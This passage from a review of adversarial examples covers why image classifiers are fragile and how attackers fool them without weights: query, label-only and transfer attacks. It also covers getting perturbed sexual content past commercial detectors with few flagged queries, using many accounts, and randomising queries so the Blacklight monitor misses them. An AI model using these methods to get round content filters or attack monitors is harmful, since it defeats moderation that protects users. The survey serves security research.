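Ilyas and colleagues also tried the reverse, removing the fragile patterns from the data. For each training picture, they adjusted an unrelated photograph until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responded to it as it did to the training picture. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples made against it, discourages the use of fragile patterns. Ordinary training on the adjusted photographs produced a network with limited resistance to attack. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, such a network kept 42.2% accuracy against perturbations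 of up to 3/255, compared with 3.7% for an ordinary one. At 8/255 its accuracy fell to 2.0%, while the adversarially trained network kept 61.6%.

#### The replies

The online journal Distill published six replies in August 2019. In one of them, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that perturbing a picture towards "cat" might add a faint trace of something visibly cat-like. He trained a simple linear classifier that could use only robust features. After training on the random-label pictures, it classified 23.5% of normal photographs correctly, more than twice the rate for guessing. After training on the fixed-rule pictures, its accuracy was 6.81%, worse than guessing. The 43.7% in the table, from the fixed-rule pictures, is therefore better evidence for invisible patterns than the higher 63.3% from the random-label pictures.

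Goh's other reply, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), shows that the definition of a useful non-robust feature also covers a useful, robust signal mixed with a useless, fragile one, which is hardly what the researchers meant. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agree, but answer that such mixtures could not have produced their result. They argue that the attack would have flipped only the useless part, so the second network would have learned to associate the useful part with the wrong label.

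Eric Wallace, another critic, suggested that the second network was copying the first, since networks can learn a surprising amount from another network's wrong answers. Engstrom and colleagues largely accept this. The experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures, so the second must be learning the features that the first used rather than copying its weights. Those features must be useful, because the second network can recognise real photographs.

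The most important reply was *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019). Nakkiran looked for perturbations that exploit the quirks of a single network. Each step of his attack pushed the target network towards the wrong label and pushed ten other networks, of the same design but with different random starting weights, towards the right one. At a budget of 8/255, the attack produced the chosen wrong label 98.6% of the time on the target but 0.8% of the time on a freshly trained network, where ordinary PGD succeeded 52.1% of the time. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with his own perturbations. The second network classified 2.5% of normal photographs correctly, compared with 23.7% when he used PGD. His perturbations contained nothing useful for classifying normal photographs, so at least some adversarial examples are bugs.

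Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed otherwise, and that fixing the bugs would still leave the useful but fragile patterns. They also thought the result supported their view, because a new network learned nothing from the perturbations that didn't carry over to other networks.

Crawford and colleagues later measured how common the two kinds are. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starts and checked how far each successful perturbation moved the copies' average output, compared with the typical difference between ordinary pictures of the two classes. If I count a shift of less than a tenth of that difference as a bug, 64.3% of successful perturbations were bugs at a budget of 1/255, 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255.

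 A perturbation can move the copies' output without producing the attacker's chosen label, so these figures are consistent with Nakkiran's 52.1%.

The bugs, perturbations built to work on one network alone, are also easier to disrupt than ordinary perturbations. Crawford and colleagues applied small random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes to perturbed pictures. The network then returned the correct label for about 86% of the pictures with single-network perturbations, while ordinary perturbations still produced the wrong label 95% of the time.

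Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, doubt that the invisible patterns should be called features. They trained networks by three methods that don't use labels: matching different crops of one picture, filling in hidden patches, and removing noise. They then added a simple classifier to each network. On CIFAR-10, pictures rebuilt from robust features gave at least 79% of the accuracy of natural pictures with every method, while pictures rebuilt from non-robust features gave as little as 31%. Adversarial examples carried over well between different architectures trained with labels, but poorly between training methods, even with the same architecture.

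This narrows Ilyas and colleagues' explanation more than it refutes it. The patterns may be shortcuts that help mainly when a network learns from labels, but many classifiers learn that way, and an attacker can exploit a shortcut as easily as any other pattern.

### Geometry that puts every picture near a boundary

Some mathematicians have tried to prove that small perturbations must exist, whatever patterns the data contain. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) did so for convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image and have long been standard in image recognition.

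Their theorem concerns a network that sorts pictures into two classes by the sign of a score $H(x)$, and whose weights are random. Take any fixed picture whose values lie between −1 and 1. With a probability of at least 95%, a single gradient step leads to a picture $x'$ with

$$\operatorname{sign} H(x') \neq \operatorname{sign} H(x) \quad\text{and}\quad \|x'-x\|_2 = O(1).$$

$O(1)$ means that the step's length stays below a constant that depends on the network's design but not on the picture's size. A picture with $d$ values, most of them not close to zero, has a length of roughly $\sqrt d$, so the necessary change is about $1/\sqrt d$ of the picture's length. For a photograph with 150,528 values, this is 1/388 multiplied by a constant that the theorem does not specify. No attack could do much better, because fooling even a random linear classifier requires a change of this order.

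The main idea of the proof is fairly simple. With high probability, the score starts no further than some constant $a$ from zero, and its gradient has a length of at least $C$. Within a distance of $2a/C$ of the picture, the gradient changes by at most $C/3$, so its length stays above $2C/3$. Following the gradient for that distance changes the score by at least

$$\frac{2a}{C}\times\frac{2C}{3}=\frac{4a}{3}>a,$$

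which is enough to flip its sign. In other words, the network is nearly linear over the short distance that matters. This is close to Goodfellow and colleagues' argument, with a proof for one family of networks.

The theorem covers only a restricted family of networks. The number of layers must stay fixed as the image grows, and the layers must not widen too much from one to the next. The activation functions (the non-linear operations between layers) must be smooth, which excludes the very common ReLU, although Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that similar methods would cover it. Most importantly, the theorem is about networks with random weights, as they are before training, and such networks aren't accurate. "Most" in the title refers to most random choices of weights. The theorem shows that the weakness is present before training, but not that training must preserve it.

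Bubeck and Sellke's *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021) does apply to trained networks. Suppose that a network with $p$ weights learns from $n$ examples with $d$ values each, that the labels contain some random errors, and that the network fits the examples so closely that it partly fits the errors too. Then, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors,

$$L \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

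where $L$ is the steepest rate at which the network's output can change as the picture changes. Roughly $n$ weights can be enough to fit the examples, but a smooth fit takes about $nd$. For the 60,000 training digits in MNIST, with 784 pixels each, $nd$ is about 47 million. The law assumes that the data spread out in all directions somewhat like a high-dimensional bell curve, so the requirement may be lower for real pictures, which vary in fewer ways.

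Under Bubeck and Sellke's law, a developer can remove the obstacle to robustness by using more weights, although a larger network isn't automatically robust. The law guarantees a steep slope somewhere, but not necessarily near any particular photograph. Daniely and Mehalel's theorem applies to nearly any given picture, but only before the network is trained.

Nakkiran's reply demonstrates that fitting wrong labels can make a classifier fragile. He generated pictures that were all black or all white, apart from slight pixel noise, and mislabelled 10% of them. On a scale from −1 for black to 1 for white, a simple linear rule withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet-18 trained on 10,000 of these pictures until it fitted 99.9% of the labels gave a different answer on almost every test picture after a change of 0.01. When Nakkiran stopped training after one pass through the data, the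 network was still robust. The data contained no fragile patterns to learn, so the weakness came from fitting the wrong labels.

### Networks that accept far too many inputs

Salvatore and colleagues start from a different observation, that a network will confidently classify an enormous range of meaningless images as a cat. They define a network's "perceptual manifold" for a class as the set of all images to which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9. They argue that if this set extends in nearly every direction, any photograph will be close to it, and a small perturbation will be enough to move the photograph into it.

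To sample the set, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the network is confident. They then measure in how many directions the samples vary. If $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_D$ are the variances along the samples' main directions, the measure, or participation ratio, is

$$d_{\mathrm{PR}}=\frac{(\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_D)^2}{\lambda_1^2+\dots+\lambda_D^2}.$$

If the samples vary equally in $k$ directions and not at all in the others, the result is exactly $k$.

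For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy, the dimension was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. For a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it was over 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. Volume usually grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, which is why the researchers call the mismatch between networks and people "exponential misalignment".

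They then compared 18 networks with different levels of robustness. As they had predicted, networks with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional sets, and random images lay further from those sets. Even the most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250. Samples from ordinary networks look like noise, but in a network with 71% robust accuracy, samples from a few of the lowest-dimensional classes looked like a horse, a dog or a deer.

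The correlation is striking, but the measured dimension isn't independent of the sensitivity it is supposed to explain. The sampling starts from noise, which varies in every direction. If a faint change is enough to make a network classify noise as a cat, the sample will still be almost pure noise and the measured dimension will be high. The high dimension may therefore be largely a sign of the network's sensitivity rather than its cause. One of the researchers' own controls fits this reading. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, had a participation ratio above 135,000 for "a photo of a bedroom" and about the same for a string of random letters.

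The comparison also understates the dimension for people. The figure of 10 or 20 comes from collections of photographs, but people would accept many other images as a cat, including the same photographs with faint static added. In the researchers' simplified model, which treats the set of accepted images as an ellipsoid, the distance from a random image to the set shrinks from about 22 to about 7 as the dimension rises to its maximum. A budget of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 picture allows a distance of at most 1.74, so high dimension alone does not bring the set within the budget in that model, although the distances in real non-robust networks were much smaller.

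### Features that overlap inside the network

The last explanation concerns how a network stores what it has learned. Each layer turns the picture into a list of numbers, and researchers often find that a property such as "has fur" corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists. ResNet-18 has to separate ImageNet's 1,000 classes using a list of 512 numbers, which has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, so some of the directions must overlap. Researchers call this superposition. It usually does little harm, because any one picture contains only a few of the properties the network can represent.

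An attacker can combine properties in ways that ordinary pictures don't. Suppose the direction for "gibbon" overlaps by 0.05 with the directions for 100 unrelated properties. Raising one of those properties by 0.1 adds only 0.005 to the evidence for a gibbon, but raising all 100 by that amount adds 0.5. Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022 that adversarial examples might work this way, and two later groups tested the idea.

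In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. They controlled how much the networks' features overlapped by changing how often each feature occurred. More overlap generally made the networks more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced the overlap.

Gorton and Lewis couldn't control superposition in a full-sized network, so for ResNet-18 they looked for indirect signs of it using sparse autoencoders, which try to break a layer's activity down into separate features. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of robust versions of the network more accurately, which suggests less overlap between features. PGD also raised the average number of active features in the final stage from 126 to 351, as one would expect if the attack pushes on many features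 at once. They acknowledge that this evidence does not show how much of the weakness is due to superposition.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) built an artificial task in which they could calculate the best attack from the overlaps. PGD's perturbations pointed in almost the same direction as the calculated ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. When they gave the network enough room to keep every class separate, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

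Stevinson and colleagues also tested image classifiers by narrowing the layer just before the final scores. When that layer had only two numbers to represent CIFAR-10's ten classes, the overlaps between classes strongly predicted how an attack would affect the scores of classes other than the original and the target (a correlation of 0.89). With ten numbers, the correlation fell to 0.16. Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers have plenty of room in that layer and are still easy to attack, so overlap between the final classes can't fully explain this weakness. Features in earlier layers may still overlap, and the researchers found that weight decay, a common training technique, can squeeze features together even in a wide layer. They conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial examples to exist.

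### Which explanations fit together, and which predict shared weaknesses?

Most of these explanations are compatible because they describe different parts of the same process. Near-linearity lets small changes add up, and superposition helps determine which changes a network is sensitive to. Daniely and Mehalel's proof also relies on near-linearity. The huge sets that Salvatore and colleagues measured could result from any of the other causes.

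Researchers disagree mainly about the primary cause. Ilyas and colleagues argue that the fragile patterns are in the data, while Gorton and Lewis think that superposition may come first. Gorton and Lewis reinterpret the relabelling experiment, suggesting that the perturbations activate mixtures of useful features that overlap inside the first network, and that the second network learns from those mixtures. Stevinson and colleagues' experiment with separate classes can't show which view is right, because every input in their artificial task was genuine evidence for one class, so there were no fragile patterns for a network to find. A decisive test would require a realistic network in which researchers could remove the overlap without changing the data, and nobody has yet built one.

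Three of the explanations give a reason why different networks share weaknesses. In the linear account, networks trained on the same task learn similar weights. Ilyas and colleagues argue that networks learn the same fragile patterns from similar data. To test this, they trained five architectures on the fixed-rule pictures they had made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples worked best on the architectures that learned most from these pictures.

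Superposition leads to shared weaknesses only if different networks arrange their features in similar ways. Stevinson and colleagues tested this in their artificial task by varying how features occurred together. When the features occurred independently, networks with different random starts arranged them differently, and 5% of attacks carried over from one network to another. When features occurred in linked pairs, 33% did. When all the features were linked, the networks had nearly identical arrangements and 98% of attacks carried over. Real photographs contain many such links. For example, wheels tend to appear with roads, and fur with ears.

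The geometric results give no reason to expect different networks to share the same weaknesses. Two networks with independent random weights may both have a decision boundary close to every picture, but in different directions. The same is true of two networks that each classify a huge set of images as cats. A weakness that comes from fitting a few wrong labels may also be specific to one network.

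An attacker who downloads a model's weights can exploit both the weaknesses it shares with other models and those specific to it, but only the shared ones help in attacking other models. Larger perturbations seem more likely to exploit shared weaknesses, judging by Crawford and colleagues' figures. At a perturbation size of 1/255, most successful perturbations depended on weaknesses specific to one network. At 8/255, almost all of them also affected the separately trained copies, although the attack was not designed to do so.

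## What can an attacker do without the weights?

Publishing a model's weights adds to the danger only if attackers could not do the same harm without them. An attacker without the weights can send images to the target model and learn from its outputs (a query attack). They can also compute a perturbation on a surrogate model and hope that the target makes the same mistake (a transfer attack).

### Estimating a gradient from scores

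Suppose an online service returns a score $F(x)$ for the label that interests the attacker. To find out how one colour value affects the score, the attacker raises that value by a small amount $h$, sends the altered picture and compares the two scores:

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_j} \approx \frac{F(x+h\,e_j)-F(x)}{h}.$$

Here $e_j$ has a 1 in position $j$ and zeros everywhere else. Estimating the gradient this way takes one query per pixel value plus one for the original picture, or 150,529 queries for a 224 × 224 color photograph, while an attacker with the weights can compute it in a single backward pass. A PGD attack with 20 steps would need about three million queries. In 2018 one commercial nudity detector charged 2.40 dollars per thousand queries. At that rate, the attack would cost about 7,200 dollars per picture.

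Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, brought the number down by changing all the values at once. They add a faint random pattern $\delta_i$ to the picture, record the score, and repeat with other patterns. Their estimate of the gradient is

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F(x+\sigma\delta_i)\,\delta_i,$$

where $\sigma$ sets the strength of the patterns. The patterns come in opposite pairs, so each pair shows whether a pattern raises or lowers the score, and by how much. The sum therefore leans towards patterns that raise it. The attack spends 50 queries on each estimate and then takes an ordinary PGD step.

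The attacker does not need all 150,528 signs, which fifty queries could not reveal. In the linear example, an attacker who made 5,000 queries of this kind would get about 55% of the signs right, enough to shift the score about 40 times as far as random guessing typically does.

The attack made the ImageNet classifier Inception v3 assign a randomly chosen wrong label to 99.2% of 1,000 pictures, within a perturbation budget of 0.05 (about 13/255). It took a median of 11,550 queries, which would have cost about $28 at the price above.

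Many services don't return a full list of scores. When the attacker saw only the top label and its score, Ilyas and colleagues started from a photograph of the target class and gradually blended in the original picture while keeping the target label on top. This worked for 93.6% of pictures, with a median of 49,624 queries. When the attacker saw only the label, they replaced the score with a measure of how often the label stayed the same after small random changes to the picture. This worked for 90% of pictures, but the median rose to 2.7 million queries.

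They also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that did not publish its list of labels and returned scores for only some of them. With a budget of 0.1, they turned a photograph of a dog into one that looked like skiers, and the service still labelled it "dog" with a score of 91%. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) reports that the attack took roughly 20,000 queries. This single picture proves that the attack was possible, but not how often it would succeed.

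### Searching without a gradient

An attacker can also try random changes to the image without using the gradient. The method in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) picks a random direction, adds or subtracts it, and keeps the change if it helps the attack. The program has fewer than 20 lines.

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) carries out such a search with few queries. The attack first covers the picture with vertical stripes, one pixel wide, that shift every colour value up or down by the whole budget. It then picks a square at random, gives each colour channel inside it a new random sign, and keeps the change if the score of the correct label falls relative to the others. The squares shrink as the search goes on.

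The attack needs fewer queries when it changes squares rather than scattered pixels, because a uniform square completely fills many of a convolutional network's small filters. On ResNet-50, it needed an average of 73 queries with squares and 339 with the same number of scattered pixels.

With a budget of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries per picture, the Square Attack fooled ResNet-50 on every test picture and Inception v3 on all but 0.3%. On a version of VGG-16, an older convolutional network, it needed a median of one query, so the random stripes alone were enough for at least half the pictures. Any wrong label counted as a success, which is a much easier goal than the one Ilyas and colleagues set.

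Random search sometimes works better than following a gradient. On one adversarially trained digit classifier, PGD with 100 random starts reduced accuracy to 36.0%, while the Square Attack reduced it to 2.4%. An attacker who has the weights can also run the Square Attack, with as many queries as their computer can handle.

### Attacks that see only the label

When a service returns only a label, most small changes to a picture don't change the output. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) addresses this with the Boundary Attack, which starts from a picture that already has a wrong label, such as random noise, and moves it towards the original. Each round tries a random sideways step that keeps the distance to the original the same. If the label is still wrong, the attack tries a small step closer. It adjusts the size of the sideways steps so that about half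 of them keep the wrong label, a sign that the boundary between the labels is nearly flat at that scale.

The Boundary Attack's final perturbations were about as small as those from attacks that use the weights. But on ResNet-50 it needed an average of 1.2 million forward passes, while DeepFool needed about 7 forward and 37 backward passes. An attacker who only wants a change that is hard to see can stop much earlier. Brendel and colleagues also fooled two commercial models from Clarifai, which recognise brands and celebrities, although these were harder to attack and some of the altered pictures had slightly noticeable noise.

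*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) estimates a gradient from labels alone. The attack finds a point on the decision boundary by repeatedly halving the gap between a picture with the wrong label and the original. It then tries many small random changes to that point and averages them, flipping the sign of those that give the right label. The average points roughly away from the correct class. The attack takes a step in that direction, returns to the boundary and repeats.

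On ResNet-50, HopSkipJump's median perturbation for causing any wrong label was 0.057 after 1,000 queries and 0.017 (about 4/255) after 5,000. The Boundary Attack's median was still 0.234 after 5,000 queries. Causing a specific label chosen by the attacker was much harder, and HopSkipJump's median was still 0.091 after 20,000 queries. An iterative attack that uses the weights reaches about 0.01.

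A later label-only attack, RayS, moves every value by the same amount and searches only for the best pattern of signs, flipping them in rectangular blocks. In tests reported in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023), it reduced the median perturbation on ResNet-50 to 8/255 with a median of 328 queries.

The table puts these results side by side. The three attacks on random directions used Inception v3, and the other attacks used ResNet-50.

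| Method | What the attacker sees | Goal | Result | Queries per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One value at a time | Scores | One gradient | No finished attack | 150,529 |
| Random directions | All scores | Chosen label, budget 0.05 | 99.2% success | 11,550 (median) |
| Random directions | Top label and its score | Chosen label, budget 0.05 | 93.6% success | 49,624 (median) |
| Random directions | Top label | Chosen label, budget 0.05 | 90% success | 2.7 million (median) |
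| Square Attack | All scores | Any wrong label, budget 0.05 | 100% success | 11 (median), 73 (mean) |
| Boundary Attack | Top label | Any wrong label, smallest change | Close to attacks with the weights | 1.2 million (mean) |
| HopSkipJump | Top label | Any wrong label | Median change 0.017 | 5,000 |
| HopSkipJump | Top label | Chosen label | Median change 0.091 | 20,000 |
| RayS | Top label | Any wrong label | Median change 0.031 (8/255) | 328 (median) |

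An attacker who will accept any wrong label can use a few hundred queries instead of the weights. The weights are still a big advantage to someone who needs a particular label and a small perturbation.

### Can a provider stop the queries?

A company that keeps its weights private can see every query, and it can limit queries, charge for them or punish the people who send them. Charging does little against the best attacks, since one that needs 328 queries would have cost less than a dollar at the 2018 price. Because of the RayS attack, hiding the model's scores is now a weak defence against attackers who will accept any wrong label, though it once looked strong.

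Punishment could be more effective. Many classifiers exist to catch forbidden material, and an attacker who probes one with nude photographs will set off the filter again and again. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore argue that the total number of queries is the wrong measure of cost. They propose

$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}}\,c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}}\,c_{\text{flagged}},$$

where $Q_{\text{flagged}}$ counts the queries that the classifier labels as forbidden, and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is much larger than the ordinary cost $c_0$. In every attack they examined, at least half the queries were of the flagged kind. For RayS it was 244 of the 328.

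They then redesigned the attacks so that fewer queries are flagged, borrowing from a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking. Suppose the attacker divides the path from a harmless-looking picture to the forbidden one into 1,000 steps and wants to find the first one the filter flags. Repeated halving takes about 10 queries, and the filter flags about five of them. Starting at the harmless end and going one step at a time takes up to 1,000 queries, but the filter flags only the last one. A compromise, with coarse steps first and then fine ones, takes at most about 63 queries, and the filter flags two of them.

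Debenedetti and colleagues tried the stealthier version of RayS on a commercial detector of sexual content, using 200 pictures. It needed 311 queries to reach a median perturbation of 32/255, and the detector flagged 79 of them. Ordinary RayS needed 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged. Changes of this size are noticeable, but the content stays recognisable. The detector was harder to fool than the laboratory models, probably because it accepted only ordinary image files, which store brightness in whole steps.

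Facebook's published rules impose a one-day restriction after seven violations, so Debenedetti and colleagues estimate that an attacker would need about 12 accounts to send the 79 flagged pictures, or 25 accounts with ordinary RayS. That would deter a casual user, but probably not someone who can buy accounts in bulk. The researchers based the estimate on the written rules because they attacked the detector through its own paid interface, which does not punish anyone for sending forbidden pictures. If a platform uses a detector that is also on sale, an attacker may be able to do the whole search through the paid interface and upload only the finished picture.

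Stealth increased the total number of queries far more for attacks with an L2 budget, by a factor of 350 to 1,420. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, object that such attacks treat unflagged queries as if they didn't count. They calculate that on X, which allows 2,400 posts a day, a stealthy version of HopSkipJump might use up 10 accounts on 100 flagged posts and about 400 more on the million unflagged ones. Their own attack chooses its steps according to how much more a flagged query counts than an unflagged one. If it counts 1,000 times as much, the attack tests a point about a thousandth of the way along the path instead of halfway. This and a similar change to the gradient estimate cut the query total, weighted in this way, by up to 40% in some settings.

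Providers can also look for the attack itself, because an attacker searching for a perturbation sends many nearly identical pictures. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) describes three such monitors. One compares the pictures each account sends. Another, Blacklight, cuts every query into overlapping pieces and compares their digital fingerprints. The third counts how many of an account's pictures lie close to the boundary between two labels. The first two can wrongly flag innocent customers, such as one whose security camera sends a series of almost identical stills.

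Attackers can adapt to a monitor once they know how it works. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) reports a label-only attack that adds randomness to its queries so that their fingerprints no longer match, and the monitor Blacklight detected none of its attempts. A provider who keeps the monitor's design secret might do better, but published tests cannot show by how much. Monitoring also does not help when the classifier runs on a device that the attacker owns, such as a phone, because the attacker can query it without the provider knowing.

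### Attacking a substitute

A transfer attack may send no queries, because the attacker can run PGD or a similar method on the surrogate and submit only the result. Szegedy and colleagues noticed in 2013 that many adversarial examples also fool models other than the one they were made for. In a simple case from *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), two classifiers trained on different sets of digits to tell 3s from 7s ended up with similar weights, which fits the linear account.

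Early attackers trained the surrogate to imitate the target. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) began with a small set of digit images, had the target label them, and trained a surrogate on the labels. They then made a copy of each image, altered in a direction that strongly affected the surrogate's output, had the target label the copies, and trained the surrogate again. Each round doubled the number of images and added new ones where their labels would be most useful for learning the target's decision boundaries.

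Papernot and colleagues tested surrogate-based attacks on digit classifiers that they had trained through Amazon's and Google's online services. Perturbations computed on a logistic regression surrogate, trained on 800 answers, made Amazon's model misclassify 96.19% of the digits. Amazon's documentation indicated that its model was also a logistic regression, which must have helped. They could not find out what kind of model Google used, but its error rate reached 97.72%. They also found a way to train a neural-network surrogate with 2,000 queries instead of 6,400, which lowered the error rate on Amazon's model only from 96.78% to 95.68%.

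These were easy targets because the perturbation budget was 0.3, large enough to be plainly visible, and handwritten digits vary far less than photographs. Brendel and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that nobody had yet shown the method to work on more varied images.

The surrogate can be a different kind of model from the target. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) tested neural networks, logistic regression, decision trees and other methods, and found that adversarial examples largely carried over from one type to another.

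Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, moved on to large photographs and did without imitation. They attacked several ImageNet networks at once, since a perturbation that fools all of them is less likely to depend on the quirks of one. As the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) sets it out, the attack looks for a picture $x'$ that minimises

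$$-\log\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{k}\alpha_i J_i(x',t)\Big)+\lambda\|x'-x\|.$$

Here $J_i(x',t)$ is the probability that network $i$ gives to the chosen label $t$, and $\alpha_i$ sets how much that network counts. The last term keeps the change small, and $\lambda$ sets how much this term counts.

Liu and colleagues then submitted the pictures to Clarifai's general image-labelling service, knowing neither its design nor its training data. Of the pictures made with VGG-16 alone, 57% received labels unrelated to their content, compared with 76% of those made with the ensemble. Clarifai used its own list of labels, so the researchers counted a targeted attack as successful if the label it returned was close in meaning to the chosen one. Targeted attacks succeeded for 2% of the pictures from VGG-16 and 18% of those from the ensemble.

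### Why a chosen label is harder to transfer

An untargeted attack succeeds if it lowers the target model's score for the correct label enough for any other label to overtake it. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, any of the 999 wrong labels counts as a success. The surrogate and the target therefore only need to use similar evidence for the correct label. For a targeted attack to transfer, they must also use similar evidence for one particular wrong label, and that label must score higher than all the others. A perturbation can easily weaken the evidence for "panda" in both models but push one towards "gibbon" and the other towards "sloth".

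*Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) points out that targeted and untargeted attacks are the same when there are only two labels. If a filter sorts pictures into "allowed" and "forbidden", the only wrong answer for a forbidden picture is "allowed", so an untargeted attack gives the attacker the label they want. The higher success rates of untargeted attacks are therefore more relevant for many security systems.

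### Transfer rates today

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than a hundred transfer attacks and tests them under the same conditions. The tests used 1,000 pictures and a perturbation limit of 16/255, and most of the perturbations were computed on ResNet-50. The table gives success rates on ResNet-50 itself, on VGG-16, which is also convolutional, and on two transformers, Swin and ViT.

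| Attack | Goal | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Swin | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative gradient sign | Any wrong label | 99.6% | 36.5% | 15.7% | 7.5% |
| The same with momentum | Any wrong label | 99.9% | 57.9% | 28.1% | 14.5% |
| L2T | Any wrong label | 99.5% | 95.1% | 86.4% | 63.2% |
| OPS | Any wrong label | 99.8% | 98.8% | 96.3% | 90.6% |
| L2T | Chosen label | 100% | 80.5% | 84.3% | 41.5% |
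| OPS | Chosen label | 84.4% | 19.7% | 24.8% | 13.0% |

The iterative gradient sign attack almost always fools its own surrogate but often fails on other networks, because it exploits details they do not share with the surrogate. A single gradient step did worse than the iterative attack on ResNet-50, at 49.2%, but better on VGG-16, at 54.6%. Momentum, which carries part of each step's direction into the next, makes the search less sensitive to those details.

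L2T and OPS go further by calculating the gradient on many altered versions of the picture. L2T learns which combinations of alterations to use, while OPS combines alterations with random noise. A perturbation that still fools the surrogate after these changes is more likely to fool a different network. Attacking several surrogates also helps. With four convolutional networks as surrogates, the success rate of the basic momentum attack rose from 14.5% to 32.2% on ViT and from 28.1% to 65.3% on Swin.

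Some of these rates overstate what an attacker could achieve in practice. The perturbation budget is twice the usual 8/255, and the surrogate and targets were all ImageNet classifiers, whereas a private model may have different labels and training data. Wang and colleagues also found that several newer attacks did no better than older ones, and had seemed better because their inventors compared them with weak alternatives. A high rate in a single paper therefore deserves some suspicion. Even so, a 90.6% success rate against a transformer, using a perturbation computed on one convolutional network, is far above what the standard methods achieve.

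A transfer attacker who cannot query the target cannot tell whether a picture will work before using it, while an attacker with the target's weights can check first and keep searching until one does. A few queries narrow this gap, because the attacker can prepare several candidates on surrogates and submit them one at a time, or start a query attack from a near miss. If each candidate has a good chance of success, the attacker may well get one through before reaching the seven violations that bring a one-day restriction on Facebook, and a monitor that looks for long series of similar pictures would have very little to detect.

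## Does publishing one model endanger others?

Most developers lack the data and computing power to train a large vision network, so many start from one that somebody else has released. *Balancing Transparency and Risk*, by Hintersdorf, Struppek and Kersting, says that a few organisations train and publish large models and a wide range of applications build on them. For example, the image generator Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text encoder, and LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, two open models that answer questions about pictures, use the same CLIP vision encoder.

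Publishing one model may endanger products from companies that published nothing. Hintersdorf and colleagues warn that an attacker can compute adversarial examples locally on a public model and then use them against a deployed system. If the system contains a published encoder, the attacker already has part of its weights. An ordinary transfer attack may still work on a system that contains no published encoder but was trained on similar images.

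### Private classifiers on public encoders

Suppose a company wants a door camera to recognise its 50 employees. It can download a vision encoder, add a new layer or two, and train the result on its own photographs, which is called fine-tuning. The version that takes the least compute trains only the new layers and leaves the encoder's weights fixed. The company keeps the new layers and the photographs secret.

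The finished classifier is $h(E(x))$, where $E$ is the public encoder and $h$ stands for the private layers. An attacker can't compute the gradient of $h$ but can compute the gradient of $E$ exactly. To pass as a particular employee, they need a photograph $x_t$ of that person and a perturbation that makes the encoder respond to both pictures in nearly the same way:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\|E(x+\delta)-E(x_t)\|_2.$$

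If the two outputs were identical, the private layers would have to return the same name for both, because they receive nothing else. A near match is often enough. Let $h$ be a single linear layer with weights $w_t$ for the employee and $w_i$ for another person, let $x_t$ score $m_i$ higher for the employee than for that person, and let the two encoder outputs lie a distance $d$ apart. The altered picture is then certain to get the employee's name if

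$$m_i > d\,\|w_t-w_i\|_2 \quad\text{for every other person } i.$$

The attacker can't check this condition without the private weights. But they need no queries and none of the company's training data, so hiding the last layers protects the company less than one might expect. The attack can still fail, since the AI-image detectors built on DINOv2 often resisted even attackers who had all the weights.

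A developer with more data may also fine-tune the encoder, which leaves the attacker's copy slightly out of date. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters in language models in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. They fine-tuned one small Llama model on three datasets for up to 800 steps, which gave them 13 versions including the original. They then attacked some versions by adding optimised numbers to the input of the first layer. Many of these attacks worked as well on the other versions as on the one they were made for.

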